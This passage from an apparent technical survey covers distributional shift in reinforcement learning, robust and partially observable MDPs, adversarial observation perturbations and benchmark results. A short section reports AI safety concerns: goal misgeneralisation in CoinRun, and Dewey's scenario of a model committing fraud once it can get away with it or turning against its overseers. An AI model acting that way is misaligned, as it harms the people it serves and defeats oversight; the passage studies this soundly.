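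A suitable prior would also help with the jammed switch. If the robot had assigned a probability of 0.01 to a jam in advance, ten failures in a row would raise that probability to about 0.998. But this would require someone to have thought of jams before the robot encountered one.

### Guessing the label of an image

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into an RL task to show the problem in a simple case. The agent receives one image from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and guesses its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again on the same image. A correct guess gives 0 and ends the episode.

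Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The agent learned to give one label for each image, and if the label was wrong, the agent repeated it at every later step. They compared this agent with two modified versions. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training images, but the unmodified agent did worst on new ones.

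For example, suppose a new image can have only three labels, and the training data give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses, without discounting.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always repeat the most likely label | Infinite, because 40% of episodes never end |
| Try the most likely label, then guess at random | 1.2 |
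| Work through the labels in order of probability | 0.5 |
| Best strategy without memory | 1.7 |

An agent without memory has to use the same guessing probabilities at every step. If it guesses the correct label with probability π each time, it makes 1/π − 1 wrong guesses on average. The average over all possible labels is lowest when the agent guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is correct, which is the rule Ghosh and colleagues give. If the labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct, guessing with those same probabilities leads to 2 wrong guesses on average, the same as choosing uniformly.

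The rules of the task are the same for new images, so the agent can fail without any change in T or O. It fails because it acts as if it were certain about images it has never seen. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this uncertainty may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs, just as peeking is not optimal in any of the training zoos. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to a policy is not a general solution, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

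They also tested a practical method on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them into one. In three games this policy scored higher on new levels than one trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and in the fourth it did about as well. When they trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started with. The combined policy's score did not fall in this way.

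### Whether one policy can be best everywhere

Irpan and Song propose that any benchmark that tests generalisation should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. They call this the principle of unchanged optimality. Researchers usually take it for granted in supervised learning, because "cat" is not also a correct label for a picture of a dog. A game with new background textures satisfies the condition too, because the textures do not change the best action.

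The condition fails if a hidden parameter changes the best action. In many simulated robotics tasks, for example, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. If gravity varies between episodes, the agent cannot determine its strength from a single observation. A policy that uses only the latest observation therefore cannot be optimal under both low and high gravity.

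Some policy still has the highest average reward across all the environments, but it may not be optimal in any of them. When an agent trains on a small sample of environments, the best policy for the sample can differ from the best policy for the whole family, so a perfect training algorithm might find an undesirable policy. Irpan and Song argue that a benchmark with this problem comes closer to testing memorisation, and that good results on it depend on the limits of the training algorithm and on similarities between the environments. They accept that a policy with a good average reward may be enough in practice.

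One remedy is to include the parameter in the state. Another is to give the policy its past observations and actions, from which it may be able to estimate the parameter. In the gravity example, the policy could calculate the acceleration from a few successive velocities.

Knowing whether T or O has changed is not enough to tell whether the trained policy is still optimal. In the two-sided room, the trained policy gives the highest long-run reward of any memoryless policy in training. It is still the best memoryless policy with the weaker switch, which changes T, and when the camera's accuracy falls to 0.6, which changes O. Mirroring the camera also changes O, but it makes the opposite policy best.

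Irpan and Song's condition guarantees only that some policy is optimal in every environment, so an agent may perform poorly at test even when the condition is met. Following the map is optimal in every zoo, and giving the correct label is optimal for every image, but the agents in those examples can still fail. Irpan and Song acknowledge that a policy can be optimal in all the training environments without being optimal in the others.

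### New states in an unchanged environment

In offline RL, the mismatch between the recorded data and a learned policy can be large even in the two-sided room. Suppose engineers record the robot in the original room while it follows its usual policy, then use the recording to evaluate a policy that always stays, with the robot equally likely to start on either side. On average, this policy would spend half its steps staying on the right, but those steps make up only 1% of the recording.

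The total variation distance between the two visitation distributions is 0.49, even though T and O are the same. The engineers have only about ten relevant examples per thousand steps for half of what the new policy does, so their estimates may be poor. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes this worse, because it tends to select actions whose values have been overestimated.

Wibowo and colleagues review several definitions that count such mismatches as distributional shift. One of them uses the ratio of trajectory probabilities under a learned model to those in the real environment. This ratio is the product of the error in the model's transition probabilities and the difference between the learned policy and the policy that collected the data. The model may be wrong because the data were limited, and the policies may differ because the agent has learned. Neither means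 the environment has changed, so Wibowo and colleagues do not count these mismatches as shifts.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, take a broader view and divide "OOD execution" into two types:

- State-based OOD execution occurs when an agent reaches a state that it did not visit often enough in training.
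- Environment-based OOD execution occurs when the agent recognises the states and actions but the transition function, and possibly the reward function, differs from training.

The paper counts both unfamiliar states and altered transitions as shifts because earlier detectors, according to its review, covered only some of the causes. Methods that measure uncertainty in value estimates could miss altered transitions, while methods that look for altered transitions could miss unfamiliar states. The paper presents a detector meant to cover both.

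The disagreement comes partly from what each group means by the training transition probabilities. Prashant and colleagues mean the probabilities that the agent experienced. An unvisited state has no such probabilities, so the agent's new experience there has nothing to match. Wibowo and colleagues mean the process that generated the data, which can stay the same in states the agent never visited. The same question came up with the 200 Procgen levels, where the test could be compared with either the sample or its source.

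Prashant and colleagues use a still broader formal condition. It flags a transition if the probability that the next state differs from the one expected from training is above some threshold. For discrete states, they suggest using the most common next state as the expected one. In the original room, "switch" fails with probability 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.05 the condition would flag it even if the robot had seen thousands of such failures. Prashant and colleagues deliberately include situations with highly random outcomes, so their condition can flag a familiar action in an unchanged environment.

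The argument for the narrower definition is that different causes need different repairs. More recordings of the right side would improve the engineers' estimates but would not fix a worn switch.

Someone who has to decide when to stop a robot needs a warning whether the environment has changed or the robot has only entered an unfamiliar part of it. The robot may also be unable to tell these cases apart. If it enters a corridor it has never visited, it has no earlier data on the corridor's floor for comparison, and perhaps nobody else does either. A definition that counts only changes in the environment as shift seems better for naming the cause of a failure, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to raise an alarm.

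### Catastrophes that were absent from training

Daniel Dewey's Alignment Forum post *my understanding of the alignment problem* describes a danger he calls "high-level distribution shift", in which the causal patterns a model has learned still hold but the broader situation changes. The model remains competent and may use its competence in ways its designers did not intend. For example, it might commit fraud once it can get away with it, or keep maximising a company's profits during a national emergency. In MDP terms, the transition function T could be the same as in training while the agent has reached a new kind of state.

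One reader objected that this did not capture the main worry, which was that a model might stay in the same environment and become more intelligent during training until it realised it could turn against the people overseeing it. The reader added that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept does not narrow anything down.

Dewey replied that the example would still fit if the harmful behaviour appeared in situations the model did not visit in training. The reader answered that this would make any catastrophe a distributional shift by definition, because the agent had caused none in training.

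The objection succeeds against a definition based on visited situations, because if every catastrophe is new to the agent, saying that a shift came before it does not help to explain it. But it fails against the definition of Wibowo and colleagues, which excludes changes that come only from the agent's learning. Under their definition, no shift occurs when a model's policy changes and it becomes more capable in a fixed environment.

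But under that definition, a catastrophe can happen without any shift. Suppose a dangerous state occurs independently about once in a million steps. An agent that trains for 100,000 steps has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. If the agent then works for ten million steps, it will almost certainly meet it, even though the probabilities haven't changed. Checking that the test environment matches the training environment would not prevent this. The designers would need to search for the dangerous state deliberately or limit what the agent can do in it.

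### Environments that change over time

An environment can also change while an agent is learning or working in it. Wibowo and colleagues consider obstacles that move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations keep changing, but this is not a shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start moving two cells at a time, or at random, the transition probabilities change, which is a shift.

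Data can therefore vary over time in a constant environment. If the robot in the two-sided room starts on the right and follows its usual policy, its probability of being on the left is 0 at first, 0.81 after one step and 0.89 after two. In probability theory, this sequence of positions is not stationary, because its distribution changes over time. But T and O are the same at every step, so this is not the non-stationary regime of Wibowo and colleagues.

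Changes in the transition dynamics can themselves follow a fixed rule. Suppose obstacles move one cell per step on weekdays and two cells per step at weekends. An engineer who compares Friday with Saturday will conclude that the transition function T has changed. But if the state includes the day of the week, a single T covers both days and there is no shift.

The same method works for any change over time if we add the time t to the state:

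T\*((s′,t+1)|(s,t),a) = Tₜ(s′|s,a)

Here Tₜ is the transition function at time t. The new function T\* never changes, even when Tₜ changes erratically, so every non-stationary environment becomes a stationary one. But each time occurs only once in a run, so training that ends at step 1,000 provides no data about T\* at step 1,001 unless something connects that step to earlier ones. This is the same problem as in the jammed switch example, with time as the unfamiliar context.

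The larger model is useful when changes follow a pattern and training lasts long enough to reveal it. An agent can learn how the obstacles move on weekdays and at weekends if it trains for a month, but not if it trains only from Monday to Friday. Training can also be too short to reveal random changes. If the weather changes with probability 0.01 at each step, an agent that trains for 50 steps has about a 60% chance of meeting only one kind of weather. Under a model that includes the weather and its rule of change, the arrival of the other kind would not count as a shift, but the agent would still be unprepared for it.

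### Shift in the definition of goal misgeneralisation

Some AI safety research uses the idea of distributional shift without specifying what has to change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that remain capable in a new environment but appear to pursue the wrong goal. Its definition requires some aspect of the environment, and therefore the distribution of observations, to change at test time, but does not specify which aspect.

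In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still avoid obstacles, but it behaved as if its goal were reaching the end of the level rather than the coin.

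If the state includes the level's layout, moving the coin changes only the starting distribution, as in the lava world. In a contextual MDP, moving the coin introduces contexts that had probability zero in training. A definition that counts only changes to T would exclude this change. The optimal policy is still the same, because going to the coin is best in both kinds of level. However, going to the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in training, so training did not favor the optimal policy.

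A general definition is reasonable here because many kinds of change could separate two goals that coincided in training. But requiring the environment to change seems too strict. If the coin were in the middle of one level in a million, an agent might never see such a level in training and then run past the coin when it met one in testing. The failure and its cause would be the same as under a shift, even though the distribution of levels had not changed.

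## Defining a shift by the set of changes allowed

The definitions above all compare the training environment with a test environment, but designers often have to choose a policy before anyone knows what the test environment will be like. They can instead list the environments the agent might meet and judge each policy by its result in the worst of them. T at test can then differ from T in training, as long as it belongs to the list. The guarantee covers only the environments on the list, so most disputes about this approach concern how to draw it up.

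### The robust Markov decision process

Iyengar (*Robust Dynamic Programming*, 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, 2005) independently developed this idea for transition probabilities. A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single transition function T with a set of transition functions, called the uncertainty set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the agent picks actions to maximize the return and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks transition probabilities from the set to minimize it.

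In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation gives the best achievable value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. The robust version adds a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ min over P in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′)]

U(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions allowed after action a in state s. A planner can start with any values, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and approach the solution, as in an ordinary discounted MDP.

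Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its nominal value is 9. Suppose also that the test distribution can be any distribution within total variation distance 0.2 of this one. In the worst case, the good outcome's probability falls by 0.2 and the bad one's rises by 0.2, so the value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. With more than two outcomes, we find the worst case by moving probability 0.2 to the worst outcome, first from the best outcome and then from the next best if the best has less than 0.2.

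Planning for the worst case can change which action is best. If another action always gives 8, an ordinary planner chooses the gamble, but a robust planner chooses the certain 8 when the radius is above 0.1, because the gamble's worst case is then below 8.

### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the choice of distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another. A set with this property is called (s,a)-rectangular. The property makes the problem tractable because the global search for the worst T splits into many small searches like the one above. If the choices are linked, the T that does the most harm in one state may help the agent in another, so the search has to account for these effects over the whole run.

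A real fault often changes the effects of several commands together. Suppose the robot with the commands "go left" and "go right" can see which side it is on, and a technician has connected its motors either correctly or the wrong way round. The robot can find out which with one try. If "go left" takes it to the right, it uses "go right" from then on and earns 1 on every later step. But the smallest rectangular set that contains both wirings also contains an environment in which both commands take the robot to the right. No wiring fault would do this, but that environment is the worst in the set, so the robust value is 0.

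Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how the set's structure affects the problem's difficulty. The table gives their results, as Suilen and colleagues report them, for discounted rewards and convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members.

| Structure of the set | Kind of policy that is sufficient | Finding a policy's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each state and action | No memory, no randomness | Polynomial time |
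| Independent for each state, but actions may be linked | No memory, may need randomness | Polynomial time |
| States may be linked | May need memory and randomness | NP-hard |

No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. A designer may therefore have to choose between a rectangular set that includes impossible faults and a realistic set that is too hard to plan with.

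### Perturbed observations

Designers can also keep T fixed and allow a set of changes to what the agent sees. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, calls this model a state-adversarial MDP. An adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) instead of the true state s, chosen from a permitted set B(s), such as the positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The agent acts as if it were in ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. Each adversary is one choice of O, so the model defines a set of possible observation rules.

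For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies an equation much like the robust one:

V(s) = min over x in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|x) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The minimum is now over what the agent sees instead of where its action leads. Evaluating a given policy is no harder in principle than before, but finding the best policy is harder because there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

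The two-sided room shows why. Suppose "stay" and "switch" always work, γ is 0.9, and the adversary can make either side look like the other. The table gives the worst-case return of several policies.

| Policy | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay if it sees left, switch if it sees right | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always switch | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Stay or switch with equal probability | 5 | 5 |

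A robot that starts on the left is guaranteed to earn 10 only if it never switches, regardless of what it observes. That policy earns nothing if the robot starts on the right, where always switching would earn 5.3, so no policy is best from both sides. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any given random one, but here no deterministic policy matches the random policy from both sides.

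The difficulty arises because the policy links the agent's choices across states, even though the adversary chooses separately for each true state. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and can choose a separate action for each one. In the state-adversarial model, the agent has to use the same action probabilities in all the states that the adversary can make look alike. For example, being more likely to switch helps the robot when it is on the right but hurts it when it is on the left.

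Designers who know how often the robot starts on each side can look for the policy with the best average, but they can no longer use the step-by-step method that finds one policy for all states. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving its model. The 2020 paper instead trained agents with a penalty on large changes in their action probabilities within B(s). The 2021 paper proposes alternating between training the agent and training an adversary.

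### Sets over both transitions and observations

Some events, such as the hailstorm in the self-driving example, change both T and O. A robust POMDP covers these cases by allowing a set of possibilities for each. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Osogami, 2015) and *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Saghafian, 2018) developed planning methods for such models, but they make different assumptions about nature. According to *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), Saghafian does not assume that nature always works against the agent.

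Bovy and colleagues put all the uncertainty into the transitions by making the observation part of the state, as in the earlier rewriting of POMDPs. This can make a rectangular set non-rectangular. For example, the camera's accuracy on the left becomes part of every transition that ends on the left. If nature has to choose a single value for that accuracy, it can't choose the transition probabilities for different states and actions independently.

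*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that faces one of a finite number of POMDPs and does not know which. It proves that any such problem can be converted into one where only the transitions and rewards vary, or one where only the observations and rewards vary, and that optimal policies carry over. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) keeps the observation rules fixed and lets the environment choose transition probabilities from a rectangular set at every step, using observations of its own.

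### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

A set of allowed changes leaves open when nature chooses among them. Bovy and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature chooses once. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but its strength varies, so nature can choose again at every step. Nature may also settle on a choice partway through, as when a town tries several positions for its drone monitors before fixing them in place.

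The example of the robot with uncertain wiring shows how much this can matter. If the technician connects the motors once, the robot gets a reward of 1 per step after its first try. If someone can rewire them before every command, the robot can't use its experience, and the most it can guarantee is an average of 0.5 per step, by choosing at random. If that person can also see the command before rewiring, the robot can't guarantee any reward. In a fully observable example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent's value is likewise 150 if nature chooses before the agent acts and 30 if nature sees the action first.

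Iyengar proved that in a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, the agent's worst-case return is the same whether nature chooses the transition probabilities once or chooses again at each visit to a state. The agent needs no memory in this setting, so it faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, and the choice that was worst for it the first time is still the worst.

Under partial observability, the agent generally needs memory, and Bovy and colleagues show that this argument then fails even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. In their example, the agent receives one of two observation sequences before it acts, and an unknown probability q affects its reward after either one. If nature can choose q again each time, it sets q to 0.1 after one sequence and to 1/3 after the other, and the agent's best guaranteed value is 65½. If nature has to use a single q, the agent can guarantee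 66⅔ by adjusting its action probabilities after the second sequence so that a lower q raises the reward there by as much as it lowers the reward after the first.

The gap in this example is under 2%, but whether nature chooses once or repeatedly also determines what a guarantee covers. Nature can always repeat its first choice, so a policy that is safe against repeated choices is also safe against a single one, though it may be more cautious than necessary. Assuming a single choice when the dynamics keep changing is more dangerous, because the guarantee may not hold. For example, a guarantee for a drone with a dented blade may not cover flight in gusty wind.

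Bovy and colleagues found that published methods differed, often implicitly, on whether nature chooses once or repeatedly. They class Osogami's method as one in which nature chooses at every step. Saghafian describes a single unknown model that stays the same, but according to Bovy and colleagues, his solution method lets nature choose repeatedly. They also prove that an optimal policy exists for any robust POMDP with a finite number of steps, but whether one always exists for discounted problems with infinitely many steps remained open.

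### A belief over possible shifts

Instead of preparing for the worst member of a set, an agent can try to work out which member it is in. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan write each possible shift as σ and let the agent keep a joint belief b(s,σ) over the hidden state and the shift. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′,σ) = O(o′|s′) Σₛ T(s′|s,a;σ) b(s,σ) / P(o′|a,b)

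The formula applies the usual prediction and correction steps to every shift at once. A shift that predicted the observation well gains probability. The belief must cover the state and the shift jointly because each observation depends on both. The formula has no term for switching between shifts, so it assumes that the shift stays the same throughout the run, as with the dented blade.

Their main result is that, for any finite number of remaining steps, the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief. For example, suppose the robot is on the right with one step remaining, and its switch either works with probability 0.9 or is jammed. The robot can try the switch or call a person, and calling is worth 0.5. If b is the probability that the switch is not jammed, the best achievable value is the larger of 0.9b and 0.5. Its graph is flat up to about b = 0.56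 and then rises in a straight line.

Standard POMDP planners depend on this shape because it lets them store the value function as a list of linear pieces instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs. Ceriscioli and Mohan note that Osogami's form of uncertainty preserves the shape, but Saghafian found that more general kinds of ambiguity can destroy it, as they also note.

The theorem secures less than it may seem to:

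- It concerns the form of the value function and not the time needed to compute it. The number of linear pieces can grow very quickly with the number of steps.
- If there are infinitely many possible shifts, each piece is a function over all of them, so a computer cannot store it as a finite list of numbers without some further simplification.
- The theorem does not cover an unlimited number of steps.
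- The agent maximises its average return under its prior. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular shift.

The result is not very surprising for a finite set of shifts, because one can treat the pair (s,σ) as the hidden state of a single POMDP, as in the combined model of a family of environments, and ordinary POMDPs already have value functions of this shape. The paper's contribution is mainly to connect this property with a causal description of what changed.

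The robot that may have either swapped motors or a mirrored camera shows how acting on a belief about the fault differs from preparing for the worst case. An agent that believes swapped motors are more likely always moves right, and earns nothing if the camera is mirrored instead. A robust agent, which prepares for the worst case, chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average under either fault. Which agent is preferable depends on how much the designers trust the estimated odds of each fault.

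### How to choose the set

One objection to robust planning is that the size of the set is arbitrary. In the gamble above, the decision depended on whether the radius was more or less than 0.1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction with the same main title as the survey, suggests using data to choose the set, which would include all transition probabilities within confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. Suppose the switch worked in 90 of 100 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% interval of about 0.136 on either side of 0.9. After 10,000 attempts, the margin would be 0.014.

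This removes the arbitrariness, but the interval covers only the error in estimating the training environment, not how much a switch might wear out later. As data accumulate, the set shrinks towards the training probabilities and eventually gives almost no protection against a shift. Confidence intervals are a good basis for the set only if the environment is expected to stay the same.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts with a fixed policy and a minimum acceptable performance, then calculates the largest change in the observation probabilities that the policy can tolerate. Robust planning methods, by contrast, generally take the set of allowed changes as given. In the two-sided room, the trained policy's long-run share of time on the left equals the camera's accuracy, so if the designers require a share of 0.8, they can accept any accuracy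 down to 0.8. An engineer may find it easier to judge whether a camera will ever become that inaccurate than to propose a radius. The calculated limit applies only to that policy and that kind of change.

Another objection is that planning for the worst case makes an agent too cautious in all the other cases. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Several policies may have the same worst case, and the robust criterion does not distinguish between them. The paper proposes choosing one such that no other policy does at least as well under every distribution in the set and better under at least one. In the earlier example, a certain 7 and the gamble with a worst case of 7 are equally good by the robust criterion. The best-effort rule selects the gamble, which is worth more under every other distribution in the set. But the rule only breaks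 ties, so if the certain payment were 7.01, the robust agent would take it and give up the gamble's nominal value of 9.

Excluding unrealistic changes from the set can reduce excessive caution. Singh and colleagues argue that a ball around the whole training distribution includes many unrealistic changes, while causal methods let experts specify which variables can change but usually allow changes of any size. They allow only changes that fall within both sets. In their medical example, the age distribution of patients may differ between hospitals by a limited amount, but the effect of a drug at a given age stays the same. This seems the most promising way to avoid excessive caution because it excludes changes for a stated reason. However, it requires a correct causal graph, and their main result assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that only variables with no causes inside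 the model can shift.

Designers with data on how often different conditions occur can also choose not to require safety in every case. Suilen and colleagues describe methods for finding a policy that is robust in environments that together account for, for example, 99% of the probability. A drone operator could estimate this probability from weather records. This approach leaves out the worst 1% of conditions, which may be the storms that matter most.

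None of these replies helps with a change nobody thought to include. If the set allows the switch's success rate to fall from 0.9 to 0.7, the guarantee does not cover a switch that jams. Some common sets exclude new outcomes by design. In the standard interval MDP, which gives each transition probability an upper and a lower limit, a transition that is impossible in the nominal model must stay impossible. A belief over shifts has the same gap, since a shift with a prior probability of zero still has probability zero after updating.

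A larger set covers more shifts, but its guarantee is less useful. At a radius of 0.9, the set allows all the probability in the gamble to move to the bad outcome, so the gamble's worst-case value is 0. A robust agent would then prefer a guaranteed payment of 0.01 to a gamble with a nominal value of 9. Zhang and colleagues limit their adversary for a similar reason. If it could replace any state with any other, the agent's observations would no longer carry information about the true state.

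## Controlled experiments that change one part of the environment

The bounds and guarantees above limit how much a change in T or O could affect a policy's performance. To find out how such changes affect neural network policies, researchers train agents in a simulator, change one part of it and measure how much performance drops. They know what they changed, so they don't have to infer the cause from the agent's data. But they still have to choose how large to make each change, and that choice limits what they can conclude about T and O.

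### The lava world

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each on a single lava map. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and can learn from stored experience. A2C adjusts its policy directly and learns only from its current behaviour. When the safe crossing moved one cell up or down, the average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode.

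Such averages mix two kinds of failure. In the later version of the grid by Altmann and colleagues, the agent receives −1 for each step and −50 for falling into a hole, which ends the episode. Episodes stop after 100 steps. An agent that soon falls into a hole scores a little below −50, while one that walks into a wall throughout scores −100. A designer would care a lot about which failure occurred, since only the first destroys the agent. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), which uses 5 × 5 maps with one lava cell, therefore measures how often the agent solves a map separately from how often it ends in the lava.

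The lava result is also poor evidence for separating the effects of changes in T from those of changes in O. Moving the crossing changes the starting distribution, T or the set of states, depending on the definition, and the test included no sensor fault for comparison.

The harm from the new map depends partly on how the designer presents it to the agent. Leike and colleagues suggested two remedies: a policy that senses the lava and reacts to it, and a policy that keeps as far as possible from the lava of the training map. Altmann and colleagues' method is closer to the first. Their agents receive only the nearby cells, the cells they can reach in one move, or the distances to the nearest objects. Altmann and colleagues report that these agents generalise better to moved holes than agents that receive the full map. A hole directly to the left looks the same to an agent with one of these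 limited views wherever the hole is on the map, so a new map can produce observations the agent has already seen in training.

### Noise on observations and on actions

In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), Gu, Shi and colleagues present more than sixty tasks with separate modules for disturbing the agent's observations, its actions and the environment. In one test, they trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and then added Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions. They plot the results as curves, and the table gives the returns that Wibowo and colleagues list for this experiment.

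| Noise during evaluation | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5751 | – |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3790 | 34% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3072 | 47% |

If we count noise added to the agent's commands as a change in T, the observation shift reduced performance far more than the transition shift at the same noise level. This does not show that learned policies are generally more fragile to changes in O, because a standard deviation of 0.10 is not comparable across the rows. The results also come from only one algorithm, one robot and three random seeds.

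The same error of 0.10 means different things for speed, joint angles and motor commands because their units differ. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a return of 5751 implies an average speed of at least 5.7 metres per second. An error of 0.10 metres per second is less than 2% of that speed. An error of 0.10 radians in a joint angle is about six degrees. Motor commands range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.10 is 5% of the range.

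Observation noise also passes through the policy's network before it reaches the motors. If the network's output changes three times as much as its input, an observation error of 0.10 changes the command by 0.30, which is three times the action noise in the comparison. A fairer test would match the two kinds of noise by how much they change the commands the motors carry out.

Total variation distance is not a common scale either, since it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so adding Gaussian noise of any size to observations or actions makes the distance from training about 1, its maximum.

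Deviations of this size already occur in training. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, each episode starts by default with random displacements of up to 0.1 in the robot's position and random velocities with a standard deviation of 0.1. But in training the readings match the robot's actual position, while in the noise test they contain a new error at every step. These errors probably ruin the run more than any unfamiliar value does.

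Gu and colleagues give another reason not to equate the size of a disturbance with its harm. They let a language model choose the observation errors for a four-legged robot called Ant, within a fixed range. PPO's performance fell more than it did under uniform random noise from the same range.

Choosing other noise levels could probably reverse the ranking in the table. Raising the noise level from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the loss from action noise by 12 percentage points, but increases the loss from observation noise, which is already close to total, by only 5. Some larger action noise would presumably cause as large a loss as observation noise of 0.10.

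Gu and colleagues also changed the physics, but those results cannot be compared with the noise tests. For example, they varied Ant's gravity between about 9.8 and 19.6 while a different algorithm was still learning. The noise tests used frozen HalfCheetah policies that had been trained without noise. This difference matters because Gu and colleagues found that returns fell especially quickly when training had not included the disturbance.

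In a third HalfCheetah experiment, PPO trained with noisy rewards scored 6812 and 6351 in tests without noise, both higher than the ordinary policy's score. Wibowo and colleagues point out that the experiment compares differently trained policies, so it does not measure how a reward shift affects a fixed policy.

### Colours, cameras and robot arms

*RL-ViGen* (2023), the benchmark of visual changes, concludes that no existing method handles all of its tasks and kinds of change. Wibowo and colleagues sorted the published scores by which part of the environment had changed. The table shows some of their results for Adroit, a simulated robotic hand. Each figure is the percentage by which a method's success rate fell from its training level.

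| Method | Colours, easy | Colours, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 24 | 30 | 17 | 81 |
| SGQN | 30 | 64 | 18 | 43 |
| SRM | 12 | 45 | 9 | 81 |
| SVEA | 18 | 55 | 18 | 81 |
| VRL3 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 76 |
| CURL | 99 | 99 | 29 | 73 |

In the hard tests, PIE-G's performance fell by 30% when the colours changed and by 81% when the camera moved. PIE-G takes its image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which may make it robust to changes in colour but not in viewpoint. For CURL and VRL3, new colours reduced performance more than a moved camera did. The same was true of PIE-G in the easy tests. Which change reduces performance more therefore depends on both the method and the severity of the change.

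The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had no matching tests under the original conditions. They instead estimated each method's training level by averaging the last tenth of its published learning curve. SVEA scored 8% above its training level in the easy weather of CARLA, a driving simulator, which is one sign of the imprecision. The labels "easy" and "hard" also do not represent a common scale across the different changes.

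The bigger difficulty is that the two classifications differ. Wibowo and colleagues count only the moved camera as a change in O, but under Chen and colleagues' scheme PIE-G's 30% and 81% would both be effects of observation shifts. The physics of the hand don't change in either case, so these figures provide no evidence about T in the ordinary sense of how the world responds to an action.

Losses also vary widely when the same component changes. SVEA gained 8% in easy weather and lost 96% on new road layouts. Both tests count as changes in the starting distribution, so knowing which component changed would not have helped anyone predict which test SVEA would fail.

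RL-ViGen comes closest to changing the physics when it replaces one robot arm with two other models. In the re-analysis, seven methods lost 75% to 84% of their performance with the new arms. With the original arm and a new background, they lost 30% to 90%. Methods that tolerated new backgrounds well were hardly better than the rest at controlling an unfamiliar arm. However, the test doesn't isolate changes in T, because the new arms also look different.

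### Five changes in one gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues found no earlier study that had changed each of their five components separately, in the same environment, while agents were still learning, so they ran one. In their experiment, an agent has to reach a goal in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, and it sees only a square window around itself. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO for 400 episodes and made one change after episode 250, with five runs for each combination.

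| Component | Before episode 250 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Observation mechanism | The window shows the cells in their true positions | The window's contents move by one cell in both directions, wrapping round at the edges |
| Policy implementation | The program uses exact action scores | The program rounds the scores |
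| Transition dynamics | Obstacles stay still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
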